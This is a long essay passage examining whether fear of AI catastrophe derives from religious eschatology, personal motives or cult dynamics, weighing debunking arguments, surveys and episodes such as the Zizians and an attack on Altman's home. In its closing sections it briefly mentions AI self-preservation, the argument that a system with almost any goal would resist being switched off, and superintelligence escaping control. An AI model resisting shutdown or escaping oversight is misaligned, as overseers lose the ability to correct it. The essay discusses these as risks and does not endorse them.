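In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most things a person can, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Huxley does link transhumanism to eugenics, since he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon after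 his essay on transhumanism.

Torres has also made the religious charge directly. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres describes a secular faith that promises gods and immortality, and separates two beliefs within it. The first, a descriptive belief, is that digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones, probably within decades. Elon Musk, for example, has written that humanity looks more and more like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The second belief is normative, that people ought to welcome their replacement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should embrace it.

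Torres has good evidence that some influential people hold these beliefs, but it is less clear that the beliefs belong in one bundle with the fear of AI. One of Ozy Brennan's objections, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people who take part in it. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both sides believe in voting and free speech, and might miss that they disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen also share assumptions, including that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology. Yet Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, and Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths.

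People can also accept one item in the bundle without the others. Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The original paper seems to allow for this. A summary by Globaia, a non-profit education group, includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes. But that caveat weakens any inference from the bundle to a particular person, so someone would have to ask a safety researcher whether she wants to replace humanity.

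Brennan's most important objection is that the dispute is mainly factual. Someone who thinks AI might drive us extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, whatever either of them believes about the far future. Torres is a good example, because Torres rejects the whole bundle but agrees with many of its adherents that new technology could end humanity and that AI research should stop. Brennan quotes Torres's view that a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time if advanced technologies keep developing at the present rate, and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

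Yudkowsky is an example of why the values and the forecast should be judged separately. Truthdig quotes him as saying that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though he adds that people don't face that choice now. Most people would find that trade appalling. His willingness to make it is a good reason not to let him decide what humanity should become, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

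### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

Philosophers have already had this argument about the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology without God. Ancient Greek writers mostly saw history as a cycle. Jews and Christians came to see it as heading towards judgment and redemption, and modern thinkers kept the direction but replaced salvation with a better society. Löwith thought this made the idea of progress illegitimate, because modern people claimed to rely on reason alone but had taken their central idea from religion without admitting it.

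Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress did not simply come from eschatology. As Moynihan explains the reply, the world kept failing to end during the Middle Ages, and people slowly stopped thinking that God directed every event. They began to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries and inventions that built on earlier ones. Blumenberg also argued that in Christian eschatology God breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress extends a process already under way into the future.

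Blumenberg did think that Christianity had left behind a set of questions. For centuries it had told people what history was for and how it would end. People still wanted to know after they stopped trusting its answers, so they turned to the idea of progress. The modest claim that knowledge accumulates was well supported, but it could not explain the purpose of all human history, and people who tried to make it do so produced grand and irrational theories. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea takes over a position that an old one has left. He placed the fault mainly with Christianity, which had created the expectation of an answer but not satisfied it.

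Moynihan gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who was certainly not a believer but wrote with great feeling about the eventual death of the sun and stars, as if it made all human effort pointless. Moynihan suggests that a person can feel cheated of eternity only if part of him still expects it. Christianity may explain why the prediction upset Russell so much, but he based the prediction itself on sound physics.

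Blumenberg's account fits AI rather well. Someone can make the modest claim that a machine more capable than us might do things we cannot stop. The same person may then claim that superintelligence is the purpose of evolution or the answer to every human problem. If Blumenberg is right, we should expect both claims from the same people, and the second should not count against the first.

Löwith's account would be more damaging to the fear of AI, but his target was belief in progress, which most people who dismiss that fear share. Andreessen has called predictions of AI catastrophe religious speculation, but The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) observes that his own manifesto, with its repeated "we believe", reads like a creed, and that such announcements have made critics suspicious. If descent from eschatology is enough to disqualify a belief, it also disqualifies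 Andreessen's optimism.

### When a belief's cause counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin without showing that the origin bears on its truth. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis. He may have been right to suspect Lemaître's motives. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, as expected if the early universe had been hot and dense, and most physicists accepted the theory that Hoyle had mocked as the "Big Bang".

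Even so, origins sometimes matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, contrasts two cases. In the first, someone suggests that Karl Marx developed his ideas about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, a reader still has to look at the reasons Marx gave. In the second, a person decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Her belief is unjustified because the coin has no connection with the truth. Once she realises how she formed it, she ought to give it up unless she can find other support.

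Kahane puts arguments of this type into a standard form:

1. *Causal premise.* Some cause X explains a person's belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* X is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth.
3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise is much harder to establish than it looks. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. According to Kahane, a cause unrelated to the truth discredits a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. A person may also come to believe something for a bad reason, look into it, and go on believing it for good reasons. A critic has to rule that out, or show that the supposed good reasons were themselves a product of wishful thinking.

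Tracing a belief to a disreputable cause may undermine the believer's grounds for holding it, but it does not settle whether the belief is true. Nor does it support the opposite belief, which may have an equally disreputable cause. Philosophers have used this kind of argument against religion itself. Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* examines whether psychological explanations of belief in God can discredit it without committing the genetic fallacy.

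Roger White is more doubtful that learning what caused a belief does much by itself to discredit it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with a cause that is also a good reason. White believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Saying "you only believe that because..." therefore doesn't discredit a belief until someone shows that the cause was a bad one. Even then, White thinks most of the objection's force comes from something other than the belief's cause.

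*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) retells a story about the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He was disturbed to think that he held his view because of where he had studied. According to White, the troubling part is the disagreement. Cohen has learned that many able people who know everything he knows have reached the opposite conclusion, and this would be just as worrying if he had never thought about the causes of his own opinion.

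Vavova thinks White goes too far. If a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it even if nobody disagrees with her, because she has evidence that she made an error. That evidence counts even though it contains no information about Maine. But many irrelevant influences are harmless. Everyone's upbringing affects what they believe, and it would be absurd to give up all those beliefs. Vavova concludes that learning about an influence should change a belief when it gives the believer good reason to think she has made an error.

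A person who discovers that her fear of AI has Christian origins therefore has to work out how similar this is to learning that hypnosis caused her fear. On White's view, the discovery may add almost nothing, because she already knew that well-informed people such as Yann LeCun disagree with her. On Vavova's view, it could matter a lot, but only if the Christian influence has led her to misjudge the evidence.

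### The argument applied to AI risk

Put into Kahane's form, the argument from religious origins goes like this:

1. People believe that AI could destroy humanity because they have inherited religious expectations about the end of history.
2. Those expectations do not track the truth about AI.
3. The people who believe that AI could destroy humanity are therefore unjustified.

The first line of argument is the weakest. Nearly everyone who grew up in Europe or North America has been exposed to the same religious inheritance, including those who think the danger is nonsense. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, both grew up in western Europe. LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction and Hinton thinks it is serious, and their shared background cannot explain the difference. Nor can it easily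 explain a change of mind. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. His cultural inheritance had not changed, but AI systems had improved.

The history Moynihan describes makes this problem worse for the critic. If Christianity produced both a longing for the end and a dread of it, someone who inherited the tradition might feel either, so the critic still needs to explain why this particular person is afraid.

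A more careful critic could say that religion influences the fear indirectly, because people who have absorbed stories about the end of the world may find such an event easy to imagine and mistake that ease for evidence. This is plausible, and psychologists have found that people often judge vivid events to be more likely than they are. But it makes religion one influence among several, which is much less than Kahane's causal premise requires. It gives a worried person a reason to check each step of the argument with some suspicion, but she can keep her belief if the steps hold up.

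The second line is mostly correct. Medieval monks knew nothing about computers, and nobody should raise an estimate of AI risk because of something in the Book of Revelation. A partial exception is the theologians' debate over whether unlimited power must come with goodness. This is a logical question, and some of them argued carefully that the answer is no. A modern reader can check their reasoning and learn from it that a very capable agent might lack good aims, though not how likely engineers are to build one.

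The third line follows only for people whose belief has no other support, such as someone who absorbed the fear from films and sermons and never asked whether it was true. It does not apply to anyone who relies on the behaviour of AI systems and on arguments about how developers train them. Those reasons could be bad, but a critic would have to examine them to show that.

A critic may reply that people from the Extropian email list invented these reasons to support a belief they already had. Yudkowsky fits this charge poorly, because he at first wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as he could and gave up that hope when he became convinced of the danger. The charge is also easy to test, because the arguments are public and people with no stake in transhumanism can assess them. In March 2024 several leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed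 a statement in Beijing that AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks. Yao spent decades in American universities, so he has had plenty of exposure to Western ideas. Still, if a scientist from a different religious background reads the same arguments and is persuaded, Christianity becomes a less likely explanation for their appeal.

The argument from origins can legitimately be used against appeals to agreement. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who pointed out that if evolution would have given everybody a certain attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everybody has it is no evidence for it. Likewise, if a hundred researchers fear AI only because they all absorbed the same story, their agreement is no evidence that the fear is justified.

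### The belief that history has a final state

Debunking arguments work best against beliefs that do not rest on further reasons. Kahane makes this point about ethics, where people eventually have to rely on intuitions they cannot support with anything more basic. If a critic shows that such an intuition came from an unreliable source, the belief may have no support left. Engineers can usually test a technical claim, but the AI debate also includes larger beliefs about the meaning and direction of history, which are much more vulnerable to debunking.

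Moynihan is most suspicious of the belief that history has a final, perfect state. Some people who worry about AI hope that an aligned superintelligence would find the best answers to all our problems and end disagreement. They sometimes add that humanity should lock those answers in and spread them through the universe. Moynihan compares this hope with the Christian millennium.

Kahane's form of the argument is strong here. No society has reached a perfect set of values, and people have revised or abandoned many values that earlier generations thought were settled. It is hard to say what observation could have suggested that history is about to reach a final state, so an inherited expectation is a plausible cause of the belief, and that expectation has no known connection with the truth. Someone who finds the idea of a final state obvious but cannot say why should become less confident in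 it.

A final state could simply mean an arrangement that never changes. Computers can copy instructions exactly, so a machine might in principle preserve one set of goals for much longer than any government has lasted. This is a technical reason to think that some arrangement, possibly a terrible one, could become permanent, but not that it would be the right one. The AI risk argument depends only on the technical claim, because it is about a permanent loss of control. Someone can accept it and still expect people, if they keep control, to go on arguing about how to live for as long as they exist.

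Dropping the belief in a perfect final state would still change what some people do about AI. If everything will be solved forever once the right machine exists, almost any risk or sacrifice to get there can look reasonable, and so can rushing to build it before somebody else builds the wrong one. Moynihan warns that the size of the imagined prize encourages this rashness. He thinks people should try to make the world "survivable rather than solved", with room for later generations to correct mistakes, including mistakes about what is valuable.

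He has similar doubts about the wish to fill the universe with conscious minds. Christian thinkers once believed that God had made the best possible world and so must have filled it with life. Astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, and some longtermists now treat filling the universe as humanity's job. A person who counts trillions of unborn people among the victims of extinction may be influenced by this tradition. But extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive now, and people can object to that without a theory about the destiny of the cosmos.

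Moynihan applies this criticism to his own book, *X-Risk*, which ended by considering whether intellect might have a cosmic duty to triumph over nature. He now suspects that he was stretching a sensible idea to meet a religious need. He also thinks that people who mock secular religions have not escaped religious influence, since they inherited their ideas too. He says plainly that AI may pose extreme and even existential risks, and he wants people who worry about AI to look out for distortions of this kind because people who face a real danger need to see it clearly.

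## Emotional need, self-interest and the charge of a cult

The history of an idea rarely explains why one engineer believes it and a colleague does not. Critics who try to explain the difference usually point to motive, saying that people fear AI because the fear gives them a purpose, earns them a living or keeps them in good standing with their friends. Marc Andreessen made versions of all these charges in a 2023 essay, and critics have repeated parts of it since.

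### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He wanted to answer a "hysterical freakout" that he said had reached Washington and Brussels. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he compared the freakout to the Salem witch trials.

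The essay borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because it shut down their legal competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) explains that in the AI version, the Baptists are missionaries for the panic and the bootleggers are people who stand to make money from regulation. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but the resulting law left those banks bigger than before.

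He then gives three reasons why people might warn about AI without good grounds. Some want credit for the importance of their work, and he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others work as safety experts, so "they are paid to be doomers". The rest, he says, belong to a cult, and this is obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area.

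Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, with his own glosses in brackets, to show that the cult is millenarian. He interprets the coming transformation of society as the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events as airstrikes on data centres and AI bans. The "new, purified world" becomes a world with AI bans, and the believers' reward is that everyone admits they were right. The last two glosses are a stretch. A world without advanced AI would look much like the world of 2015, which people did not regard as purified.

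Andreessen also says it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that readers should consider the arguments on their merits. He offers some arguments of his own, including that a machine is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone, and he asks what would falsify the fear. He says he would not normally question people's motives, but does so here because he finds their position so extreme.

### Critics on the right, on the left and in technology

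By 2026 the charge had reached the White House. Donald Trump posted a picture of himself above the words "Americanism, Not Effective Altruism!", and Vice President JD Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!", according to Blaze Media's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026). Vance's remark seems hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a fantasy, because if it were, there would be no need to tell anyone to stop.

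A second column from Blaze Media (2026) calls the fear "The Evil God Delusion". It argues that Christians and other monotheists know that no evil god can exist, even if people try to build one, so they should reject a theory that predicts one. But a Christian can be sure of that and still fear a virus. The AI risk argument requires a very capable machine with the wrong goals, which would not have to be a god either.

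Critics on the left more often suspect a sales pitch. At a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the extinction scenario a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound powerful and distracts from their more ordinary harms. Wallens is similarly suspicious of warnings that look like a public service, whether they come from chief executives or former employees.

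People who work in technology have compared the fear of AI catastrophe to religion for years. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revived a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who called the fear "Religion 2.0", with a promise of immortality and a God that believers build themselves. In 2023, Yann LeCun said the fear was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

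These critics cannot all be right about the same people. According to Townhall, Shyam Sankar of Palantir believes an ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers", which implies that the researchers are sincere. Marx says the industry tells the story because it is useful. Evidence about whether a particular executive is sincere would help decide between Sankar and Marx. Ball tries to combine the two accounts. He thinks technology companies promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did so with such success that they came to believe it themselves.

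### Fear as advertising

Techdirt's article, written by the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, uses a comparison with Facebook to explain how a company might advertise a product by saying that it could kill the customer. When critics said that disinformation on Facebook had swung elections, they were also telling advertisers that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything. In the same way, an investor who hears that a company might build something powerful enough to end civilisation may decide to buy shares. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Dolina Krzemowa nagle przestraszyła się AI* (2026), extends the argument to governments. It calls fear the world's most profitable industry and says that politicians who are afraid of Chinese AI find it easier to approve subsidies and tax breaks for American companies.

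The fear of AI catastrophe is much older than the products it is said to advertise, which suggests that it didn't start as advertising. Norbert Wiener gave his warnings in 1960, and Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about superintelligence long before anyone could buy access to a chatbot. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI talked about AI attacking humanity, and said that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks and had land in Big Sur to escape to. He may have been showing off, but ChatGPT was still six years away, so he had no chatbot to promote.

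The hype theory is better at explaining why the fear is so widely known. A company can repeat a sincere warning because doing so is good for business, and journalists will report it because the company is famous. Wennerberg is willing to assume that safety researchers are sincere and not compromised by industry. That seems right for most of them, though their employers could still profit from what they say.

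### Whether the fear fills a need for meaning

Sankar's "God-shaped hole" is the best-known version of the claim that fear of AI meets an emotional need. In a 2025 interview that Blaze Media quotes, he added that "the people who have religion are the most skeptical" and that for transhumanists AGI "becomes what they wish were true". This suggests a test. If the fear is a substitute for religion, people without a religion should be more inclined to it.

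Surveys of the public do not find this. *God or the Machine?* (2026) includes two studies of religiosity, one measuring anxiety about AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and the other measuring how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The second study also covered possible reasons, such as a dislike of "playing God".

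A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023 found similar results. TechSpot reports that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity and 22 per cent disagreed. According to Daily Maverick (2023), 32 per cent of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI posed such risks, compared with 24 per cent of other Christians.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a smaller survey from October 2025, in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to people handing over more and more control to AI. Religiosity did not predict how worried they were. People who called themselves spiritual were slightly more worried, but the twelve personal traits in the analysis together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in worry.

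These results are only weak evidence against a simple substitution theory. Sankar was talking about a few thousand people in California, and a survey of Chileans can't show what those Californians need. A churchgoer may also dislike AI for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, such as the bad sermons it writes. Christianity Daily reports that in a 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent of the others were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

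The best study of end-time belief itself is by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies and then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. It measures five things:

- how near a person thinks the end is
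- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural power will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will turn out to be good or bad

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant then read about one of five groups of global risks, chosen at random. Unregulated AI was an example in the technological group, so only about a fifth of the sample considered it. Across the five groups, people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks to be more severe. Those who expected God to cause the end were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent it. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused these reactions.

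Billet does think such beliefs can be comforting. He told DW that people can bear distressing threats more easily if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Someone who works on AI safety may well believe they have a part to play, but the AI risk argument includes no utopia after the catastrophe. Many of Sankar's targets would count as non-religious, and the non-religious people in Billet's sample did not see the end of the world as a good thing.

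Some psychologists suggest that the fear meets a different need, the need for someone to blame. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) says that people who feel threatened start looking for explanations and become more likely to believe in conspiracies, and it counts the idea that AI may eventually control humanity as a conspiracy theory. But it defines a conspiracy theory as the belief that a malicious group is secretly plotting. The AI risk argument does not require malice, and the companies are open about what they are trying to build.

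The dates people predict offer another test. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence will save him from death has a reason to believe that it will arrive in time. Critics had noticed forecasters who seemed to reason this way, and some called the pattern the Maes–Garreau law. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it by collecting nearly a hundred dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s, and estimating how long the forecasters could expect to live. They looked for a cluster of predictions just before the expected deaths but did not find one. Many forecasters, whether young or old, put the date a couple of decades after the time of writing.

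Both researchers belonged to institutes concerned about AI, so a critic might want someone else to repeat the study. Their result didn't make forecasters look good, though, because a predicted date that always stays a couple of decades away is suspicious for a different reason. The study is evidence against one particular motive, the wish to live long enough to be saved. Some people might still predict disaster because it makes their work feel important.

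### Money and status

If money produces the fear, people should worry more when their income depends on it, and some incomes clearly do. Weiss-Blatt points out that a $10 million donation from Elon Musk launched the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in 2021. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it while setting up his own AI company, which would have benefited if its rivals had stopped. These interests are relevant to how much readers should trust the letter.

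But most of the money in AI goes to people for building it. Programmable Mutter's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published in The Economist, describes what happened at OpenAI. Its founders made it a non-profit so that it would confront the dangers of machine intelligence. The incentives changed when investors arrived, and some employees who thought the company was too focused on the opportunities left to start Anthropic. In that case, money seems to have weakened the fear, if anything.

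AI researchers as a whole also have a financial reason to play the danger down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had published research in the field, and a majority gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. People who worry a lot may have been more likely to respond, and a 5 per cent chance is far from the certainty of a prophecy. Still, most of these researchers do not earn their living by warning people about AI.

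Status is harder to measure. *Elon Musk's Artificial God*, an essay in Liberal Currents, says that effective altruism turned wealthy technology workers into a revolutionary class, uniquely placed to save the world, a belief that is probably flattering to them. Von Neumann's remark also applies, since a programmer who says that her work could end humanity is implying that it matters more than anyone else's. A researcher could look for this motive by checking whether people worry less after they leave the field and stop gaining prestige from it. Geoffrey Hinton became more outspoken after he left Google, but by then he had little need for more prestige.

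In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) thinks that the end of the world is an elite obsession and that most people have bigger problems. He compares the present with England in 1009, when King Æthelred responded to a Viking army with three days of national prayer. Five years later, the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, but the Viking threat was real, and by the end of 1016 a Danish king ruled England.

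### Group pressure

People may be embarrassed not to worry about AI when everyone around them does. To show that group pressure causes the fear, a researcher would have to find people who raise their estimates of the risk after learning what their friends think, without hearing any new reason to.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an anonymous poll of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 per cent, already far higher than most researchers would give, to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to 60–80 per cent. These people chose to attend, so their high initial estimate is weak evidence of what other people think. The increase could have come from good arguments or from sitting in a room full of worried people, and without a comparison group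 we can't tell which. Because the poll was anonymous, respondents were less likely to have raised their estimates just to be polite.

The same difficulty affects *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which asked AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the risk. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with those ideas. This fits the view of someone who accepts the AI risk argument, that people worry once they understand it. It also fits a sceptic's view that people learn the vocabulary when they join the group, just as only Catholics tend to know much about indulgences. A better study would take sceptical engineers who have never met anyone worried about AI catastrophe, teach the arguments to a random half of them, and compare how worried the two halves become.

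However, group pressure within one community cannot explain the whole distribution of opinion. The patent lawyer Borella (2025) is amused by the "weirdness" of the rationalists and related groups, but he says that the vast majority of people who work in AI do not share their philosophies. If he is right, most of the researchers who gave extinction at least a 5 per cent chance were not members of the supposed cult. They may have read its members' writing, but reading specialists is also how people learn subjects such as chemistry.

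People inside these groups have long worried about this problem. In a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it, even if its cause is good. In 2008 the sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote a chapter on millennial thinking for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Hughes warned his fellow transhumanists about several biases: expecting utopia or doom, waiting passively for either, and believing that a chosen few will save everybody. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised quasi-religious thinking about AI risk at the start of 2026, and Abrams quotes his call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion.

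These writings explain how to notice that one is in a cult, which cult leaders do not usually do. They are better evidence of good intentions than of success in avoiding bias, because a person can know all about a bias and still have it.

### The Zizians and the attack on Altman's home

Abrams describes the Zizians as a "cult-like group" with links to six deaths. Their leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community, grew more radical, and came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI. Abrams adds that LaSota does not represent that community as a whole. Even so, rationalists who say they have studied how groups go wrong should be troubled that this one formed among them.

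In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. According to Abrams, the suspect had earlier told reporters from the podcast "The Last Invention" that AI would probably end the human race, and a manifesto listed AI executives to kill. Abrams argues that apocalyptic language makes such attacks more likely, because people who think the end is near may feel that ordinary rules no longer apply.

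Billet's survey gives this argument only a little support. People who thought the end was near were more willing to back extreme action, but the examples were government measures, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or declaring martial law. And if 61 per cent of American adults think AI poses risks to humanity, over a hundred million people hold a mild form of the suspect's belief without attacking anybody. The fear may be one cause of an attack like this, but it can't be the only one.

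Campaigners against advanced AI generally reply that violence is wrong and would also damage their cause. PauseAI, which wants to halt the training of more capable systems, tells its volunteers to stay peaceful. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI said it had expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It said it had also warned the police that AI company staff might be in danger.

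Critics often quote Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time magazine, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international treaty, and he has rejected violence by individuals. Many people still find the proposal frightening, because a government that followed it could start a war. But a state using force to uphold a treaty is different from a man with a petrol bomb, and Andreessen blurs the difference when he says that the movement is "already calling for physical violence".

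None of these crimes affects the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control. In 1856 the abolitionist John Brown and his followers dragged five settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them, and slavery was still as evil as he said. But crimes by people who fear AI do matter when we decide how people should talk about the danger of AI and which groups a frightened 20-year-old should avoid.

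### The same tests for the enthusiasts

Andreessen's bracketed definition applies at least as well to his own side, because a "new, purified world" describes the future he looks forward to far better than it describes a ban on AI. In his 2023 essay, he predicts that AI may improve "everything we care about", calls its development a "moral obligation" and looks forward to "infinite love". That autumn he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which reads like a creed and, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, treats anyone who slows AI down as practically a murderer.

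Some enthusiasts are openly religious. The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a god based on AI. He closed it after a few years and revived it in 2023. That year the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son told shareholders that ChatGPT had made him ask "What is mankind?", and he concluded that people and AI together would become a new kind of "superhuman", as Fortune (2023) reported.

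Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025 in which, Abrams says, he warned of a luddite Antichrist and possible Armageddon. Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, says that Thiel had used the name "Antichrist" in an interview to describe the people and forces that oppose technological progress. Sankar's advice that Americans ignore religious prophecies about AI would therefore also apply to Thiel, who co-founded the company Sankar works for.

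Some evidence suggests that technology can meet a need that religion used to meet. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) argues that people turn to gods for help with problems they cannot solve, and need gods less when machines seem able to solve those problems. In one of its studies, 76 business executives attended a day-long seminar on AI and came away believing that automation gives humans "superhuman" abilities and lets them "break" laws of nature. Sankar's theory would lead us to look for this kind of effect among people who fear AI, but the study found it among people who were excited about AI.

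Money and group pressure are just as easy to find among AI optimists. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Marx's newsletter, Disconnect, noted that Andreessen began saying AI would save the world soon after the market for his cryptocurrency investments had collapsed. *The Religion of the Engineers*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2023), says that he is expressing the collective wisdom of the people around him as much as his own thoughts. If financial interest and group pressure refuted a belief, they would refute both his optimism and AI safety researchers' fear, and we would have to conclude that AI will neither save the world nor harm it.

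### Which claims a motive can discredit

A motive matters most when we have to take someone's word. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk is a personal judgment, and nobody else can retrace the steps that produced it. We can reasonably ask who pays him, who his friends are and what he would lose by putting the risk at 1 per cent. The same questions apply to LeCun's judgment that the danger is negligible, which he gave while chief AI scientist at Meta.

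The case is different when the speaker gives an argument the listener can check. One step of the AI risk argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The listener can test this by looking for exceptions, such as a system whose only goal is to be switched off, or perhaps one that does not care what happens after today. She can then ask whether anyone is likely to build a useful system of either kind. The answer does not depend on whether the speaker is religious, has something to sell or belongs to a cult.

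Andreessen's argument should also be judged on its merits. He says that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive. A chess program is not alive either, but it will avoid checkmate if it can find a way, and anyone who wants to beat it has to plan as if it wanted to stop them. His argument is weak for that reason, regardless of his investments.

Motives can still distort a debate even when every argument is open to inspection, because they influence which arguments people look for. If a foundation pays fifty clever people to think of ways that AI could go wrong, they will think of a great many, and a reader who counts the arguments will become more frightened than she should be. AI companies can afford to hire far more clever people, and much of those people's effort goes into finding reasons to keep developing AI. A reader can partly correct for this by looking for the best objection to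 each argument and ignoring the number of arguments on each side.

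## The record of failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world for at least two thousand years, and it has not ended. Critics infer that the prediction of AI catastrophe is probably wrong too. This argument is harder to dismiss than those about where the belief came from or why people hold it, because it relies only on the record of past predictions.

### Jacob Coxon's warning and the reply to it

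Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived the argument in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his post about developers' fears of extinction before 2030, which Aleteia quotes at length, he also accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

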